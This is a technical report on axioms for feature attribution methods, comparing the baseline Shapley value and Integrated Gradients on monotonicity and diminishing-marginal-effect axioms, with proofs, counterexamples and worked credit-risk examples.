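# Monotonicity and marginal-effect axioms for feature attribution, and how they are proved

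## The attribution problem and two ways to solve it

Feature attribution divides a machine-learning model's output among its inputs. For example, a bank's model might use an applicant's income, debts and late payments to calculate a probability of default. An attribution method then gives each of these features a number for its share of the result. Lenders have a legal reason to want such numbers, because the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has confirmed that companies must give detailed reasons when they refuse someone credit, even if they used machine learning to decide (Chen, 2023, *Can I Trust the Explanations?*).

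Attribution methods are hard to test because nobody can look up the correct shares. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) report that they could not think of an experiment that would distinguish a faulty attribution method from a faulty model or from side effects of the test. They turned instead to axioms, which are properties a method should have whatever model it explains. This report covers a later group of axioms, which apply when people already know something about the model, for instance that the predicted risk never falls when the number of late payments rises.

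### Model, explicand and baseline

The model is a function f of n numerical features, x₁ to xₙ. The explicand, x, is the input whose output someone wants to explain. The baseline, x′, is a reference input. An attribution method takes f, x and x′ and assigns each feature an attribution, a number representing its share of the change in output from f(x′) to f(x).

Attribution methods use a baseline because people who blame an outcome on a cause usually compare it with what would have happened without that cause. For an object-recognition network, Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a black image. The choice of baseline can change the attributions. For example, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) uses the model f = x₁·x₂ and the explicand (1, 1). With the baseline (0, 0), both methods described below give each feature 1/2. With the baseline (1, 0), only the second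 feature differs from the baseline, so it receives the whole change of 1.

Attribution is easy for linear models. If f = 2x₁ + 5x₂ and the baseline is zero, the first feature contributes 2x₁ and the second contributes 5x₂. Attribution is harder when features interact, because part of the output then depends on several of them at once. The model's slope at the explicand is also not enough to determine attributions. Sundararajan and colleagues give the one-feature model f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and is flat after that. At x = 2 the slope is zero, so a method that multiplies the slope by the feature value assigns x zero attribution, even though x is the only feature and the output has risen by 1.

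### Four basic axioms

Most of the literature starts from four requirements, which Chen (2025), in *Explaining Risks*, calls fundamental because they presuppose no knowledge of the subject the model is about:

- Completeness (also "efficiency"): the attributions add up to f(x) − f(x′).
- Linearity: the attributions for a weighted sum of two models are the same weighted sum of the attributions for each.
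- Dummy: a feature that never affects the output gets an attribution of zero.
- Symmetry: if swapping two features never changes the output, and the two have equal values in the explicand and equal values in the baseline, their attributions are equal.

These axioms determine the attributions for a linear model. Linearity splits 2x₁ + 5x₂ into the one-feature models 2x₁ and 5x₂. In each of these, dummy gives zero to the missing feature, and completeness gives the full amount to the feature that is present. For models with interactions, the axioms still allow many different attributions.

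### The baseline Shapley value

In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players. To use it on a model, you have to decide what it means for a feature to be absent. Sundararajan and Najmi compare several answers in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (2020). In the one they call the baseline Shapley value, or BShap, an absent feature takes its baseline value.

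The calculation begins with every feature at its baseline value. Put the features in some order and switch them to their explicand values one at a time, noting how much the output changes at each switch. A feature's attribution is the change at its own switch, averaged over all n! possible orders. To write this as a formula, let v(S) be the model's output when the features in the set S have their explicand values and all the others have their baseline values. Then

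BShapᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out feature i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The first bracket is the probability that exactly the members of S come before i in a random order. With three features, for example, the empty set has weight 1/3, each of the two one-member sets 1/6, and the set of both other features 1/3. With two features the formula shrinks to

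BShap₁ = ½ [ f(x₁, x′₂) − f(x′₁, x′₂) ] + ½ [ f(x₁, x₂) − f(x′₁, x₂) ].

BShap compares the model's outputs only at mixtures of the explicand and the baseline, so it needs no derivatives. There are 2ⁿ such mixtures, which makes the exact calculation impractical for large n. Some mixtures may also be unlike anything in the training data. For an image model with a black baseline, they are pictures with some pixels from the photograph and the rest black.

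### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues proposed a method that moves all the features together. Integrated Gradients, or IG, follows the straight line from baseline to explicand. At each point on the line it takes the model's partial derivative with respect to the feature, which is the rate at which the output changes when that feature alone moves. It averages these rates and multiplies the average by the distance the feature has travelled:

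IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ (∂f/∂xᵢ)(x′ + t(x − x′)) dt.

Here t runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the explicand. In practice, a computer approximates the integral with a sum over points on the line, which Sundararajan and colleagues say takes 20 to 300 gradient calculations. In the flat-topped example above, the line from 0 to 2 includes the part where the model's output is still increasing, so x receives its full attribution of 1.

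IG needs the derivative to exist at almost every point on the line, so it is unsuitable for a model made of decision trees, whose output jumps between constant levels. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, give a less obvious example of failure, f = max(x₁, x₂) with baseline (0, 0) and explicand (1, 1). This model has a kink wherever x₁ = x₂, which includes the whole line, so IG does not exist there. The original paper requires only that the model be differentiable almost everywhere in the input space. The maximum function meets that condition, so the condition does not guarantee that the derivative exists along the line.

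BShap and IG are closely related, although their formulas look different. Sundararajan and Najmi divide each feature's change from baseline to input into m equal steps, treat every step as a separate player, and compute the Shapley value of this larger game. As m grows, nearly all random orders of the steps give paths close to the straight line from baseline to input, and for a smooth model the result approaches IG.

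Both methods satisfy the four basic axioms. Completeness holds for BShap because the changes along each order add up to f(x) − f(x′), so their averages over all orders do too. For IG, it follows from the chain rule. The output changes along the line at a rate equal to the sum of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)·∂f/∂xᵢ over all features, and integrating that rate gives the total change. Both methods are linear because differences, averages, derivatives and integrals are linear in f. A dummy feature gets zero attribution because the output changes it causes in BShap and its derivatives in IG are all zero. Symmetry holds for BShap because swapping the two features only rearranges the orders, and for IG because the two features stay equal along the line, so a symmetric model has equal derivatives with respect to both.

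Shapley proved that his value is the only one to satisfy these four axioms in a game whose players are either in or out. When features can take a range of values, infinitely many methods satisfy all four, because any weighted average of BShap and IG does (where IG exists). Singling one out requires further axioms. Sundararajan and colleagues claimed to have singled out IG this way, but Lundstrom and Razaviyayn report that later work found counterexamples, and they supply repaired characterizations.

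IG and BShap give quite different attributions for the model f = min(x₁, x₂) with baseline (0, 0) and explicand (1, 3), another example from Sundararajan and colleagues. IG gives the whole output of 1 to the first feature, which is the smaller one along the path from the baseline and so sets the minimum. BShap gives each feature 1/2, since the minimum stays at zero until both have changed. Sundararajan and Najmi use the same model at (5, 1) and mistakenly print BShap attributions of 2.5 and −1.5, although their formula gives 0.5 to each.

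### A worked example

One small model will serve from here on:

f(x₁, x₂) = x₁·x₂ / (x₁ + x₂), with f(0, 0) = 0,

for features that are zero or positive, and with baseline (0, 0). Chen (2023) uses it to compare the two methods and credits it to the economists Eric Friedman and Hervé Moulin. The output is zero whenever either feature is zero, and for positive x₂ it rises steadily with x₁.

For BShap there are two orders to consider. If the first feature moves first, the output goes from f(0, 0) to f(x₁, 0), and both are zero. If it moves second, the output goes from f(0, x₂) = 0 to f(x₁, x₂). The average of the two changes is half the output:

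BShap₁ = x₁·x₂ / (2(x₁ + x₂)).

BShap₂ is the same by the same argument, so the two features always split the output evenly, however unequal their values.

IG starts from the partial derivative. By the quotient rule,

∂f/∂x₁ = [ x₂(x₁ + x₂) − x₁·x₂ ] / (x₁ + x₂)² = x₂² / (x₁ + x₂)².

On the line from the baseline, the features have the values t·x₁ and t·x₂. Putting these into the derivative produces a factor t² above and below the fraction bar, which cancels. The derivative is therefore constant along the line, its average is that same constant, and multiplying by the distance x₁ gives

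IG₁ = x₁·x₂² / (x₁ + x₂)².

Swapping the features gives IG₂ = x₁²·x₂ / (x₁ + x₂)². At the baseline, the model is flat along both axes but rises along the diagonal, so it is not differentiable there. This does not affect the integral, because the baseline is a single point on the line.

| Explicand | Output | BShap₁ | BShap₂ | IG₁ | IG₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
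| (3, 1) | 3/4 | 3/8 | 3/8 | 3/16 | 9/16 |

Completeness holds in each case. At (1, 1), both methods give 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2, and symmetry and completeness require them to agree. At (3, 1), BShap gives 3/8 + 3/8 and IG gives 3/16 + 9/16, and both sums are 3/4. Raising x₁ from 1 to 3 increases the output and raises BShap₁ from 1/4 to 3/8, but it lowers IG₁ from 1/4 to 3/16.

### Axioms with a condition

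Whether that shrinkage is a fault depends on what one expects of an attribution, and the four basic axioms have no bearing on it. The axioms that do are conditional, requiring the attributions to have a certain property whenever the model has a matching one. Dummy already has this form, since it requires zero attribution for any feature the model ignores. *Shapley in Context* (Chen and Guo, 2026) generalises the idea. When a model behaves in a known way, and people clearly expect attributions to reflect that behaviour in a particular way, the method's results must meet that expectation.

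A method "preserves" the property if the conclusion holds for every model that satisfies the premise, and for every explicand and baseline that the axiom covers. Showing this therefore takes a general proof, though one counterexample is enough to refute it. The axiom does not constrain the attributions of models that lack the property.

The premises are demanding because they must hold in every context, where a context is one setting of all the features other than the one under study. Whether they hold therefore depends on the range of inputs, which the claim must specify. Over all real numbers, f = x₁·x₂ does not satisfy the premise that the model never falls as x₁ rises, because it falls with x₁ when x₂ is negative. If x₂ can only be zero or positive, the premise holds.

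These axioms come from the economics of cost sharing, which asks how users of a common service should split its bill when each demands a different amount. *Three Methods to Share Joint Costs or Surplus* (Friedman and Moulin, 1999) studied which cost-sharing methods are compatible with which requirements, including one on how a user's charge should respond to rising demand. Sundararajan and Najmi apply this framework to attribution by treating demands as feature values, the cost function as the model, and charges as attributions, with a baseline of zero. Under this translation, BShap generalises the Shapley–Shubik method and IG generalises Aumann–Shapley. Their definition of a cost-sharing problem assumes that cost never falls when someone demands more. A machine-learning model's output can fall when a feature value rises, so the attribution axiom has to state monotonicity as a premise.

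Dangxing Chen and co-authors have since applied the approach to finance, where people often know the direction of an effect before they train a model. Chen's 2023 paper covers models whose output only rises as a feature grows. *Attribution Methods in Asset Pricing* (Chen and Gao, 2024) adds axioms for effects that weaken as the feature grows (diminishing marginal effect, or DME) and effects that strengthen (increasing marginal effect, or IME). Chen and Guo extend the axioms to language models that read financial text.

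From here on, IME means increasing marginal effects. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) uses the same abbreviation for "Interactions Methods for Explanations", an unrelated attribution method from Štrumbelj and Kononenko's *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory* (2010) and earlier work. That method is also a Shapley value, but it averages over the possible values of an absent feature instead of using a baseline. For the logical expression "1 OR 1", it gives each input 1/8, because the average output with both inputs unknown is already 3/4. BShap with baseline (0, 0) gives each input 1/2.

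## When a feature only pushes the output up: the sign and growth of its attribution

In the example of late payments, the model's output never falls as the feature rises, whatever the applicant's other details are. In symbols, f is individually monotonic in feature i if

f(xᵢ, z) ≤ f(xᵢ + c, z) for every xᵢ, every c > 0 and every context z.

The running example, x₁·x₂ / (x₁ + x₂), meets this condition for both features as long as they are zero or positive.

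Chen's 2025 paper states the premise with a derivative, ∂f/∂xᵢ ≥ 0. For a differentiable model, this is equivalent to the version with differences. For a model made of decision trees, the derivative version is too weak, because the derivative is zero wherever it exists, even if the output falls at every jump. The version with differences covers both kinds of model.

Features that push the output down, as income does for the risk of default, need no separate theory. If f never rises with a feature, then −f never falls with it, and for any linear method the attributions for −f are those for f with the sign reversed.

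### The two axioms

Write Aᵢ(x, x′, f) for the attribution that a method gives feature i. The axioms are:

- Average individual monotonicity (AIM): if f is individually monotonic in feature i and xᵢ ≥ x′ᵢ, then Aᵢ(x, x′, f) ≥ 0.
- Demand individual monotonicity (DIM): if f is individually monotonic in feature i, and x* equals x except that feature i is larger, then Aᵢ(x*, x′, f) ≥ Aᵢ(x, x′, f).

AIM concerns the sign of an attribution in a single explanation, while DIM compares two explanations that share a model and a baseline. Under DIM, late payments should get at least as large an attribution for an applicant with three of them as for an otherwise identical applicant with one.

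DIM comes from cost sharing, where it means that nobody's charge falls when they demand more. AIM comes from Chen's 2023 paper, which calls it "average" because an attribution sums the whole move from baseline to explicand. The total can be positive even if some further step would reduce it. Chen's definition requires every feature of the explicand to be at or above its baseline value, but the proofs below need this only for the feature under study.

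Neither axiom requires a strict inequality. At (3, 0) the running example outputs zero whatever x₁ is, so an attribution of zero for x₁ is correct. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn use "monotonicity" for a different axiom, which compares one feature's attributions under two models.

### BShap satisfies both

In the formula for BShapᵢ, each set S contributes v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S), and v(S) does not depend on xᵢ, because feature i has its baseline value there. Raising xᵢ by c therefore changes the contribution of S by

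Δ_S = f(xᵢ + c, z_S) − f(xᵢ, z_S),

where z_S is the context in which the features in S have their explicand values and the rest have their baseline values. Individual monotonicity makes every Δ_S zero or positive. The weights are positive and do not depend on the feature values, so the weighted sum of the Δ_S, which is the change in BShapᵢ, cannot be negative. This proves DIM.

In the running example with x₂ = 1, let x₁ rise from 1 to 3. For the empty set, the context is x₂ = 0, so the output stays at zero and Δ = 0. For the set {2}, the context is x₂ = 1, so Δ = 3/4 − 1/2 = 1/4. Each set has weight 1/2, so BShap₁ rises by 1/8, from 0.25 to 0.375.

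Proving AIM takes only a small change to the argument. The contribution of S is f(xᵢ, z_S) − f(x′ᵢ, z_S), which is zero or positive whenever xᵢ ≥ x′ᵢ, so the weighted sum is too. We can also use AIM to check arithmetic. It rules out the −1.5 that Sundararajan and Najmi misprinted for the minimum function, since a minimum never falls when one of its arguments rises.

Neither proof uses a derivative, so both hold for tree models. Both use only the 2ⁿ⁻¹ contexts in which each of the other features takes its explicand or baseline value, so BShap attributions can still have the expected sign when the model breaks monotonicity elsewhere.

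### IG satisfies AIM but not DIM

If f never falls as xᵢ rises, then ∂f/∂xᵢ is zero or positive wherever it exists. IGᵢ is the average of this derivative along the line from x′ to x, multiplied by xᵢ − x′ᵢ, and both factors are zero or positive when xᵢ ≥ x′ᵢ. So IG satisfies AIM wherever IG is defined.

The running example is enough to show that IG violates DIM. When x₂ = 1, the first feature's attribution is IG₁ = x₁ / (x₁ + 1)².

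| x₁ (with x₂ = 1) | Output | BShap₁ | IG₁ | IG₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.333 | 0.167 | 0.222 | 0.111 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.375 | 0.1875 | 0.5625 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.09 | 0.81 |

The derivative of IG₁ with respect to x₁ is x₂²(x₂ − x₁) / (x₁ + x₂)³. So IG₁ grows until x₁ reaches x₂, then shrinks. As x₁ goes to infinity, the output approaches 1 and IG₁ approaches zero.

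The attribution falls because raising x₁ moves every point on IG's path except the baseline, so IG evaluates the derivative at points it did not use before. For the explicand (1, 1), the line from the baseline runs through points where the two features are equal, and the model's slope in x₁ there is 1/4. For (3, 1), the line runs through points where x₁ is three times x₂, and the slope there is only 1/16. The distance in x₁ triples but the slope falls to a quarter of its earlier value, so the attribution falls from 1/4 to 3/16. BShap avoids this problem because, as Chen notes, its new path contains the old one. In the order where x₂ moves first, for example, the old path goes from (0, 1) to (1, 1), and the new path continues to (3, 1).

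Completeness still holds, so IG₂ must rise by enough to cover both the increase in the output and the fall in IG₁. The output rises by 0.25, while IG₂ rises by 0.3125 even though x₂ does not change.

With the baseline at (0.01, 0.01), where the model is smooth, IG₁ still falls, from about 0.248 to about 0.196. The failure therefore does not come from the model being non-differentiable at the baseline (0, 0).

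IG still inherits DIM from BShap on additive models and on products of distinct features, where *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation* (Feng, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) proves that the two methods agree.

### Does DIM imply AIM?

Chen's 2023 paper calls DIM the stronger condition and states as a theorem that any method satisfying it also satisfies AIM. The one-sentence proof starts from the baseline, where all attributions are zero, and applies DIM to get to the explicand.

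This step has a gap because DIM only compares inputs that differ in a single feature. It therefore applies to an explicand and the baseline only when all the explicand's features but one have their baseline values. It doesn't apply to an explicand such as (3, 1) with baseline (0, 0), where both features differ.

The repair is to start elsewhere. Let y be the explicand with feature i put back to its baseline value and everything else left alone. Then y and x differ only in feature i, and DIM gives

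Aᵢ(x, x′, f) ≥ Aᵢ(y, x′, f).

If the right-hand side is zero, AIM follows. So the theorem needs an extra assumption that a feature left at its baseline value gets zero attribution, even when other features have moved. BShap meets it because switching feature i changes nothing when its explicand and baseline values are equal. IG meets it because the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero. Chen's definition of an attribution method does not include this assumption and requires only that all attributions vanish when the whole explicand equals the baseline.

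Without the assumption the theorem is false. Define a method by

Aᵢ(x, x′, f) = BShapᵢ(x, x′, f) − Σ |xⱼ − x′ⱼ|,

where the sum runs over all features j other than i. At the baseline everything is zero, so this is an attribution method in Chen's sense. The subtracted sum does not involve xᵢ, so raising xᵢ changes Aᵢ exactly as it changes BShapᵢ, and DIM holds. Now take f = x₁, baseline (0, 0) and explicand (1, 2). BShap₁ is 1, the subtracted sum is 2, and A₁ is −1. The model only rises with x₁, x₁ is above its baseline, and its attribution is negative.

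That method is artificial, and it also breaks completeness and dummy. Adding those two axioms, and linearity as well, would still not rescue the theorem. Take three features that are zero or positive, with baseline (0, 0, 0), and let D(f) be the three-way interaction of the model on the unit cube:

D(f) = f(1,1,1) − f(1,1,0) − f(1,0,1) − f(0,1,1) + f(1,0,0) + f(0,1,0) + f(0,0,1) − f(0,0,0).

Start from BShap, subtract x₃·D(f) from the first feature's attribution and add it to the second's. The total is unchanged, so completeness holds. D is linear in f and is zero if any of the three features is a dummy, so linearity and dummy hold. The amount transferred depends on neither x₁ nor x₂, so DIM holds too. But for f = x₁·x₂·x₃ at (1, 1, 1), where D(f) = 1, the attributions are −2/3, 4/3 and 1/3. (This method treats the first two features differently, so it does not satisfy symmetry.)

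The gap probably went unnoticed because it does not exist in cost sharing, where charges cannot be negative by definition, which builds in a condition like AIM. Moulin and Vohra (2003), in *Characterization of additive cost sharing methods*, also describe additive methods for whole-number demands. They credit Wang with the result that every additive method satisfying dummy is a weighted average of path methods. A path method starts with no demand, adds units one at a time until every user's demand is met, and charges each user for the cost increases that their own units cause. A user who demands nothing adds no units on any path and therefore pays nothing, so the missing assumption holds automatically.

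BShap still satisfies AIM despite the gap. Chen derives this from the faulty theorem, but the direct proof above does not use that theorem.

### Why IG's failure is forced

It would be convenient to modify IG so that it satisfied DIM and kept its other properties. Friedman and Moulin proved in the 1990s that this is impossible. They took additivity (the cost-sharing counterpart of linearity) and dummy for granted and considered four further axioms:

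- Scale invariance: changing the units in which a demand is measured does not change anyone's charge.
- Demand monotonicity: the cost-sharing original of DIM.
- Average cost pricing for homogeneous goods: if the cost depends only on total demand, everyone pays the same price per unit.
- Upper bound for homogeneous goods: in the same situation, no one's charge exceeds a certain cap.

Three pairs of these axioms are compatible, and each pair determines a method or a family of methods.

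| Pair of axioms | What satisfies it |
|---|---|
| Scale invariance and demand monotonicity | Random order values |
| Demand monotonicity and the upper bound | Serial cost sharing |
| Scale invariance and average cost pricing | Aumann–Shapley, the original of IG |

A random order value switches users on one after another, like BShap, but may give some orders more weight than others. Serial cost sharing, a different scheme, satisfies both demand monotonicity and a group version of it, which requires that when several users raise their demands, they do not all pay less. *An Axiomatization of the Serial Cost-Sharing Method* (Sprumont, 2010) characterises the scheme by this group requirement.

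No other combination is possible. In particular, no method satisfies both average cost pricing and demand monotonicity, so IG, which satisfies the first, fails the second. Sundararajan and Najmi call the attribution version of average cost pricing proportionality, and illustrate it with the model (x₁ + x₂)³ at (5, 1) with a zero baseline. IG divides the output of 216 into 180 and 36, in the ratio 5 to 1, while BShap gives 170 and 46.

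When demands are whole numbers, the paths that Moulin and Vohra describe show the conflict clearly. Suppose one user, Ann, demands x₁ units and another, Bob, demands one.

If a service costs 1 as soon as anyone uses it and nothing more after that, its cost depends only on total demand, so under average cost pricing Bob pays 1/(x₁ + 1). On any single path he pays 1 if his unit comes first and 0 otherwise. The paths that begin with Bob must therefore have a total weight of 1/(x₁ + 1).

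In another example, a service costs nothing until both users have at least one unit, and 1 from then on. Whoever completes the pair pays. Ann completes it only on the paths that begin with Bob, so her charge is 1/(x₁ + 1). When she raises her demand from one unit to two, her charge falls from 1/2 to 1/3, although the cost of the service never falls as demand rises.

This applies to every method that combines additivity, dummy and average cost pricing, however it weights its paths. A method that satisfies DIM for all monotonic models must violate proportionality, linearity or dummy.

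### DIM as the axiom that singles out BShap

Sundararajan and Najmi use demand monotonicity to help single out one of the many methods that satisfy the four basic axioms. They start from Friedman and Moulin's corollary that Shapley–Shubik is the only cost-sharing method that satisfies completeness, linearity, dummy, symmetry, demand monotonicity and affine scale invariance. Affine scale invariance means that a feature's units and zero point don't affect its attribution, so a temperature gets the same attribution in Celsius as in Fahrenheit.

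To extend the result to models whose output can fall, Sundararajan and Najmi turn every attribution problem into two cost-sharing problems. They first shift each feature so that its baseline is zero, and reverse its direction if the explicand would otherwise be negative. By affine scale invariance, this doesn't change the attributions. Then they add a linear function steep enough that the sum never decreases. For example, x₁·x₂ − x₁ falls with x₁ when x₂ is below 1. Adding x₁ + x₂ gives x₁·x₂ + x₂, which never decreases when both features are non-negative. The original model is the sum minus the linear function, both of which are non-decreasing, so by linearity its attributions are the sum's minus the linear function's. At (1, 1) with a zero baseline, BShap gives (1/2, 3/2) for the sum and (1, 1) for the linear function, so the original model gets (−1/2, 1/2).

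It follows that BShap is the only attribution method with those properties, under technical conditions that include bounded derivatives. The proof does not cover tree models, because no linear function can cancel a downward jump. BShap still satisfies DIM for trees, but proving its uniqueness there requires another argument.

IG has every property on the list except demand monotonicity, so only that axiom distinguishes it from BShap. The axiom also rules out any weighted average of the two methods that gives IG positive weight. For f = min(x₁, x₂) with x₂ = 3 and a zero baseline, IG₁ drops from almost 3 to zero as x₁ rises past 3, because the second feature is now the smaller one. BShap₁ hardly changes, so the average also drops, which violates demand monotonicity.

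Demand monotonicity distinguishes BShap from IG, and Feng and colleagues, who compare the two, call it "a unique feature of BShap". But serial cost sharing and the unequally weighted random order values also satisfy it.

### Is DIM worth having?

Chen's 2023 paper argues that DIM may be unnecessary in some cases. An attribution describes the whole change from the baseline, whereas DIM asks about an increase relative to x, which makes x a second, hidden baseline. Chen supports this with the model

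f = min(0.2x₁ + 0.1x₂, 0.3),

where x₁ counts long payment delays and x₂ shorter ones, and the baseline is zero. At (1, 1) the attributions should be 0.2 and 0.1. At (3, 1) DIM requires at least 0.2 for x₁, which Chen accepts. The argument then moves to (0, 4), where the output is at its cap without any help from x₁. Chen infers that a unit of either feature should count equally, which would make the attributions at (2, 2) 0.15 each, and concludes that this violates DIM.

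Recomputing the example gives a different picture.

| Explicand | Output | BShap₁, BShap₂ | IG₁, IG₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.3 | 0.2, 0.1 | 0.2, 0.1 |
| (3, 1) | 0.3 | 0.25, 0.05 | 0.257, 0.043 |
| (0, 4) | 0.3 | 0, 0.3 | 0, 0.3 |
| (1, 2) | 0.3 | 0.15, 0.15 | 0.15, 0.15 |
| (2, 2) | 0.3 | 0.2, 0.1 | 0.2, 0.1 |

Neither method attributes 0.15 to each feature at (2, 2). Even if one did, it would not violate DIM, because going from (1, 1) to (2, 2) raises both features, and going from (0, 4) to (2, 2) raises one and lowers the other. To test DIM for x₁, we should compare (2, 2) with a point such as (1, 2), where both methods give x₁ 0.15, so an attribution of 0.15 at (2, 2) would be allowed. IG satisfies DIM throughout this example, so the capped model is not evidence against the axiom. Beyond the cap, IG₁ = 0.3 · 2x₁ / (2x₁ + x₂), which grows with x₁.

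The running example makes a better case for Chen's view. At (9, 1) the second feature is the bottleneck, since the output cannot exceed 1 however large x₁ gets. IG attributes 0.81 of the total 0.9 to that feature, which may be more informative than BShap's even split to someone who wants to know what limits the output. Sundararajan and Najmi make a similar point about the minimum function, saying it is unclear which method's interpretation is better.

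Chen also suggests using the same person's earlier record as the baseline, which removes the need for DIM. If x₁ has risen since then, AIM alone guarantees that its attribution is non-negative. In the running example with baseline (1, 1) and explicand (3, 1), only x₁ has changed, and both methods attribute the full increase of 0.25 to it.

This works for explaining why a score has changed since last time, but not for a first-time applicant, who has no earlier record, or for comparing two applicants, who have no common history. If a lender uses IG with one fixed baseline to explain both applicants' scores, the one with more late payments may see a smaller attribution for them, and could reasonably conclude that late payments do less harm as they add up. AIM is enough for someone who reads a single explanation and only wants the signs to be right, but comparing explanations across people, or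 across values of a feature, requires DIM.

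## Diminishing and increasing marginal effects: the property and the axiom

Monotonicity fixes the direction of an effect, but people often also know how its size changes. In Chen and Guo's example, most people are happy to get one apple and happier with several, but each further apple adds less happiness. Lenders similarly expect that the first late payment will usually count most against a borrower.

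Chen and Gao express this kind of knowledge through two partial derivatives. ∂f/∂xᵢ is the model's slope in feature i, and ∂²f/∂xᵢ² is the rate at which that slope changes as the feature grows. Each can be non-negative or non-positive, which gives four combinations, and Chen and Gao name three of them. In *Diminishing Returns Shape Constraints for Interpretability and Regularization*, Gupta, Bahri and colleagues (2018) sort all four into two groups by whether the effect weakens or strengthens.

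| ∂f/∂xᵢ | ∂²f/∂xᵢ² | Example, x ≥ 0 | Name in Chen and Gao | Name in Gupta and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ≥ 0 | ≤ 0 | log(1 + x) | Diminishing marginal effect (DME) | Diminishing returns |
| ≥ 0 | ≥ 0 | x² | Increasing marginal effect (IME) | Accelerating returns |
| ≤ 0 | ≥ 0 | e⁻ˣ | Reverse DME (RDME) | Diminishing returns |
| ≤ 0 | ≤ 0 | −x² | None | Accelerating returns |

The missing name matters little, because if f falls more and more steeply, −f has IME, and for any linear method it is enough to reverse the sign of the output. Reversing a feature, however, can move the same knowledge into the unnamed row. Suppose the risk of default has DME in the number of late payments among the last twelve. If the lender records on-time payments instead, the risk falls as the new feature grows, and the fall gets steeper.

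The inequalities are weak, so an increasing linear model has both DME and IME. Chen and Ye (2023) used a stricter definition in the earlier paper *How to Address Monotonicity for Model Risk Management?*, requiring a positive slope that strictly decreases and tends to zero as the feature goes to infinity. The running example, x₁·x₂ / (x₁ + x₂), has DME in both features under the newer definition but does not meet the earlier one, because its slope in x₁ is zero when x₂ = 0.

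### Every context counts

As with monotonicity, the conditions must hold in every context, and a model can easily fail in just one. Chen and Ye trained a network on criminal records from Florida to predict whether people would reoffend. Their published scores show how the effect of past misdemeanours depends on past felonies:

| Misdemeanours | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score with no felonies | 0 | 0.21 | 0.49 | 0.55 |
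| Score with one felony | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.56 |

With one felony, successive misdemeanours add 0.18, 0.02 and 0.01 to the score, so the effect diminishes. With no felonies, they add 0.21, 0.28 and 0.06. The second adds more than the first, so the model lacks DME for misdemeanours. It has DME for felonies over the range in the table, because each additional felony adds no more than the one before, whatever the number of misdemeanours. A single curve of score against misdemeanours would not have shown the difference between having one felony and having none.

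### The same conditions without derivatives

A function of one variable is concave if its slope never increases from left to right. To say this without derivatives, take any three values a < b < c of feature i and any context z. Then f is concave in feature i if

[ f(b, z) − f(a, z) ] / (b − a) ≥ [ f(c, z) − f(b, z) ] / (c − b).

If the inequality is reversed, f is convex in feature i. So DME means that f is non-decreasing and concave in feature i, IME means that it is non-decreasing and convex, and RDME means that it is non-increasing and convex.

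The derivative version gives the wrong answer for many real models. Chen and Gao assume analytic functions, which have derivatives of every order, but their experiments use networks of ReLU units, which turn an input z into max(0, z). Such a network consists of linear pieces, so its second derivative is zero wherever it exists. If we checked the derivatives only at those points, every non-decreasing ReLU network would have both DME and IME. For example, max(0, x − 1) would pass as DME, even though its effect increases, since it is flat up to x = 1 and rises afterwards. The concavity test correctly rejects DME for this function.

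A concave or convex function can jump only at the ends of its domain, so a model made of decision trees has none of the four properties in a continuous feature if its output jumps anywhere in between.

For a count, such as late payments, concavity means that each step is no larger than the one before. A yes-or-no feature has only one step, so there is nothing to compare. Chen and Ye also trained a credit model on a public Kaggle dataset, with separate counts for payments 30–59, 60–89 and 90 or more days late. When the other two counts are zero, the score for zero, one and two payments in the 60–89-day group is 0, 1.7 and 2.3, so the steps are 1.7 and 0.6. Their table covers counts up to two, and in every context in it, the second step is no larger than the first for all three features. Chen and Ye had imposed monotonicity on this model but not DME, so the shape came from the data.

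### The axiom: per-unit attributions

An attribution usually grows as the feature moves away from the baseline, even if the effect is weakening. To detect the weakening, Chen and Gao divide the attribution by the distance travelled, which gives the per-unit attribution Aᵢ / (xᵢ − x′ᵢ). Let x* equal x except that feature i is larger, and let both values of feature i lie above the baseline. The axioms are:

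- DME axiom: if f has DME in feature i, then Aᵢ(x*, x′, f) / (x*ᵢ − x′ᵢ) ≤ Aᵢ(x, x′, f) / (xᵢ − x′ᵢ).
- IME axiom: if f has IME in feature i, the same holds with ≥ in place of ≤.
- RDME axiom: if f has RDME in feature i, the same holds with ≥ in place of ≤. The attributions here are normally negative, so the per-unit attribution rises towards zero.

Chen and Guo's later version compares successive steps instead of dividing by a distance, which suits words and other inputs without a numerical scale.

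With one feature, the per-unit attribution has a simple geometric meaning. Completeness gives that feature the whole change f(x) − f(x′), so its per-unit attribution is the slope of the chord, the straight line joining the baseline's point on the graph to the explicand's. When the graph bends downwards, the chord gets flatter as its far end moves right. For f = log(1 + x), with the natural logarithm and a baseline of zero:

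| x | Attribution | Per-unit attribution | Slope of f at x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 1.39 | 0.46 | 0.25 |
| 7 | 2.08 | 0.30 | 0.13 |

The per-unit attribution is an average over the whole distance from the baseline, so it does not predict the effect of the next step. At x = 3 it is 0.46, but going from 3 to 4 adds only 0.22. The per-unit attribution also depends on the baseline. Moving the baseline from 0 to 1 lowers the per-unit attribution at x = 3 to 0.35, because the chord then starts where the curve is flatter.

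When several features interact, the chord for one feature depends on the values of the others. BShap averages the chords from these different contexts, while IG averages slopes along a line on which every feature changes, so each method needs its own proof.

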